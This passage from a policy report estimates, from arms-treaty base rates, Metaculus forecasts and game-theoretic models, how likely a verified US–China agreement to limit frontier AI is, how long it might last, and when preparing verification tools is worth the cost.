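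Another obstacle is that the companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and much of that investment pays off only if they sell more capable AI or far more of it.

Lack of time may be the biggest obstacle to international restraint. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The five arms treaties counted earlier in this report took between three and 42 years from proposal to signature, with a median of six. If the chance of a verified limit is 1% a year, the chance of getting one within two years is only about 2%. Fear could make governments move faster as such a deadline approached, but whoever kept developing AI would also stand to gain more.

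### A worked estimate

The starting point is the record of proposals since 1945 to ban or halt something that at least one great power valued. Three of the resulting treaties took legal effect and gave each side some means of checking. They are the 1972 limit on missile defences, the 1987 missile treaty and the ban on chemical weapons. Three successes in 325 years at risk is 0.9% a year, or about 1%. Over five years that gives

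1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%

The next step is to adjust for how AI restraint differs from a typical proposal on that list. The multipliers below are judgements, and they apply to the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not).

| Feature of the AI case | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Open worry among the people building it | 1.5 |
| Leaders already discussing it, and perhaps more in private | 1.5 |
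| Chip controls to trade for inspections | 1.2 |
| Imitation between states | 1 |
| Substitutes that companies could sell | 1 |
| Commercial value and money already committed | 0.7 |
| Difficulty of verifying what chips and researchers do | 0.7 |
| Short time available | 0.8 |

Together these adjustments multiply the odds by 1.06, which raises the estimate from 4.9% to 5.2%. The favourable adjustments alone would raise it to 12%, and the unfavourable ones alone would lower it to 2%.

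Rivalry and difficulty of verification are easy to count twice. Every proposal on the list faced rivalry, and most were hard to verify, so the base rate already includes an ordinary amount of both. Multipliers below 1 should reflect only how much worse these obstacles are for AI than for a typical weapon. Someone who thinks data centres are easier to inspect than chemical plants would use a verification multiplier above 1.

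The last step is to correct for any tendency of forecasters to underrate change. The only measured figure that fits is the five-year result for national borders, where forecasts averaged about 7% but 10% of the borders changed. Correcting for that gap multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which raises 5% to about 7%.

This correction is weak. It is based on four events, one of them disputed, and the same study's five-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation were too high. Correcting for that error instead would cut the 5% estimate roughly in half. The correction also adjusts for a bias in human forecasts, while the 1% rate came from counting treaties. The reason to apply it at all is that a person chose the multipliers and may have been too cautious. It is safer to treat 7% as the upper part of a central range that starts at about 3%.

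A second calculation gives a similar estimate. Governments signed treaties at about 10% a year while they were actively negotiating, and three of the five treaties were both verified and in force. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Washington and Beijing open real negotiations on a limit early enough to leave three years for talks. If they do, the chance of a signature in that time is 27%, and the chance of a verified treaty is about 16%. Multiplying 16% by 25% gives an overall chance of 4%. The 25% is a guess, but if such negotiations do begin, the estimate should rise from 4% to about 16%.

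### Other starting rates and definitions

The choice of starting rate matters much more than the correction for bias. The table assumes that the adjustments for AI cancel out.

| Starting point | Yearly rate | Within five years | With the bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified treaties, if the count missed as many years of failure as it includes | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Verified treaties in force | 1% | 5% | 7% |
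| Any signed treaty | 2.1% | 10% | 14% |
| Metaculus forecast of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | 3.6% | 17% | 23% |
| Any signed treaty, counting only years of active talks | 10% | 41% | 51% |

The bias correction fits most naturally in the Metaculus row, because that number came from people's judgement. But there is reason to doubt the forecast itself. On another question, 144 Metaculus users gave a 40% chance of restrictions on American computing capacity before 2050, or about 2.1% a year. That is lower than the yearly rate other users gave for two rival governments agreeing on a limit. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the questions are worded differently and an agreement need not cap computing power. Still, it would be surprising if two rival governments were more likely to agree on a limit than one government was to restrict its own industry.

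Broader databases do not help much. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly two every three years. That total covers every country and includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so we can't use it to estimate how often two particular rivals agree to limit a particular technology.

Estimates from Plan A's supporters are close to these figures. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it will happen, and Friedman reports individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. These ranges have no five-year deadline, but under the plan the two countries agree in 2029.

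To go from 7% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about thirteen times more likely to appear if a limit on AI is coming than if it is not. The history of sudden reversals cannot provide that evidence, because hidden opposition, secret contacts and pressure from neighbours were also present in places where nothing changed, and the base rate already counts the treaties those conditions helped to produce. A US-China summit that mentions AI adds little, because the two leaders would probably discuss it either way. Trial inspections at a data centre in each country would be much stronger evidence, as would an American cap on training that Beijing offered to match, or negotiators with a shared draft and the authority to make concessions.

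### A limit could end as suddenly as it began

Two of the three verified treaties in the estimate have ended. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in 2002, after thirty years, and from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019. The third, the chemical weapons ban, is still in force. That makes two endings in about 90 treaty-years, or 2.2% a year. At that rate, a new agreement would have a 20% chance of ending within ten years. Plan A gives a higher risk for its own proposal. Friedman reports that it estimates about a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, or 6.3% a year.

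In Gan's model, a stable agreement could fail without any visible change. In his example, one country is six months behind the other when both pause. It would need twelve months of secret work to catch up, because most of its progress comes from the leader and that help fades as the gap closes. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster, and inspectors have to find violations at a higher rate to catch it in time. Above 0.056 findings a month, monitoring would use up each country's gain from the agreement.

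| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up in secret | Findings a month needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, even though neither country has built a better model in the meantime. It would last less time between countries with more similar computing power. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's assumed monitoring cost the two could not sustain an agreement even at the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure itself means little. The more useful result is that the gap between the two countries' models is a poor guide to how long their agreement will last.

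A collapse could also leave the world worse off than before. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a two-year pause would end with sixteen times as much available for a race. Because of this risk, Kokotajlo wants any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* argues that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly break down within years or decades, and that the race might then resume between more hostile governments.

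Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed major arms and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for when the whole agreement should end. Most provide only for individual members leaving early. He recommends a fixed first period, after which an organization founded at its start would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. That is short notice by treaty standards and would leave the other side little time to respond.

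### When a small chance justifies preparing

Preparing for an unlikely agreement can still be worth the money. It is worthwhile if

p × g × V > C

where p is the chance that both governments come to want a limit, g is how much preparation raises the chance that they then get a working one, V is the value of that agreement and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose p is 10% and g is ten percentage points. A programme costing $200 million is then worthwhile if the agreement is worth more than $20 billion, which is very little if it would prevent even a small chance of catastrophe. People who think that a limit would mostly delay the benefits of AI should use a negative V, and for them no probability justifies the work.

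The term g deserves the most attention. Early work would add almost nothing if officials could write the text and build the monitoring tools within weeks of deciding to act, but they probably could not build the tools for verification that quickly. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is behind schedule. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 18.9 to month 31.8, and a two-month delay in restarting after a violation shortens it to month 10.9. Cheaper and faster methods would therefore help an agreement last longer, in addition to helping it start.

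The ozone talks show how early work can help. When news of the ozone hole broke, governments had already planned a meeting to adopt a binding protocol, so they did not have to start negotiations from scratch.

Treaty text takes less work to prepare than verification tools, but it goes out of date faster. A cap on computing power loses force as algorithms improve, so a draft with a fixed number may be useless in three years, while a procedure for revising the number would still work. Scher and colleagues have published a draft, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures that need less political will than a full agreement. Those steps make sense even at a 3% chance of a verified limit, provided they are also useful without one. Better inspection methods, for example, would also help domestic regulators. Expensive steps that only a signed agreement could use, such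 as fitting monitoring hardware to most of the world's AI chips, should wait until governments are negotiating.
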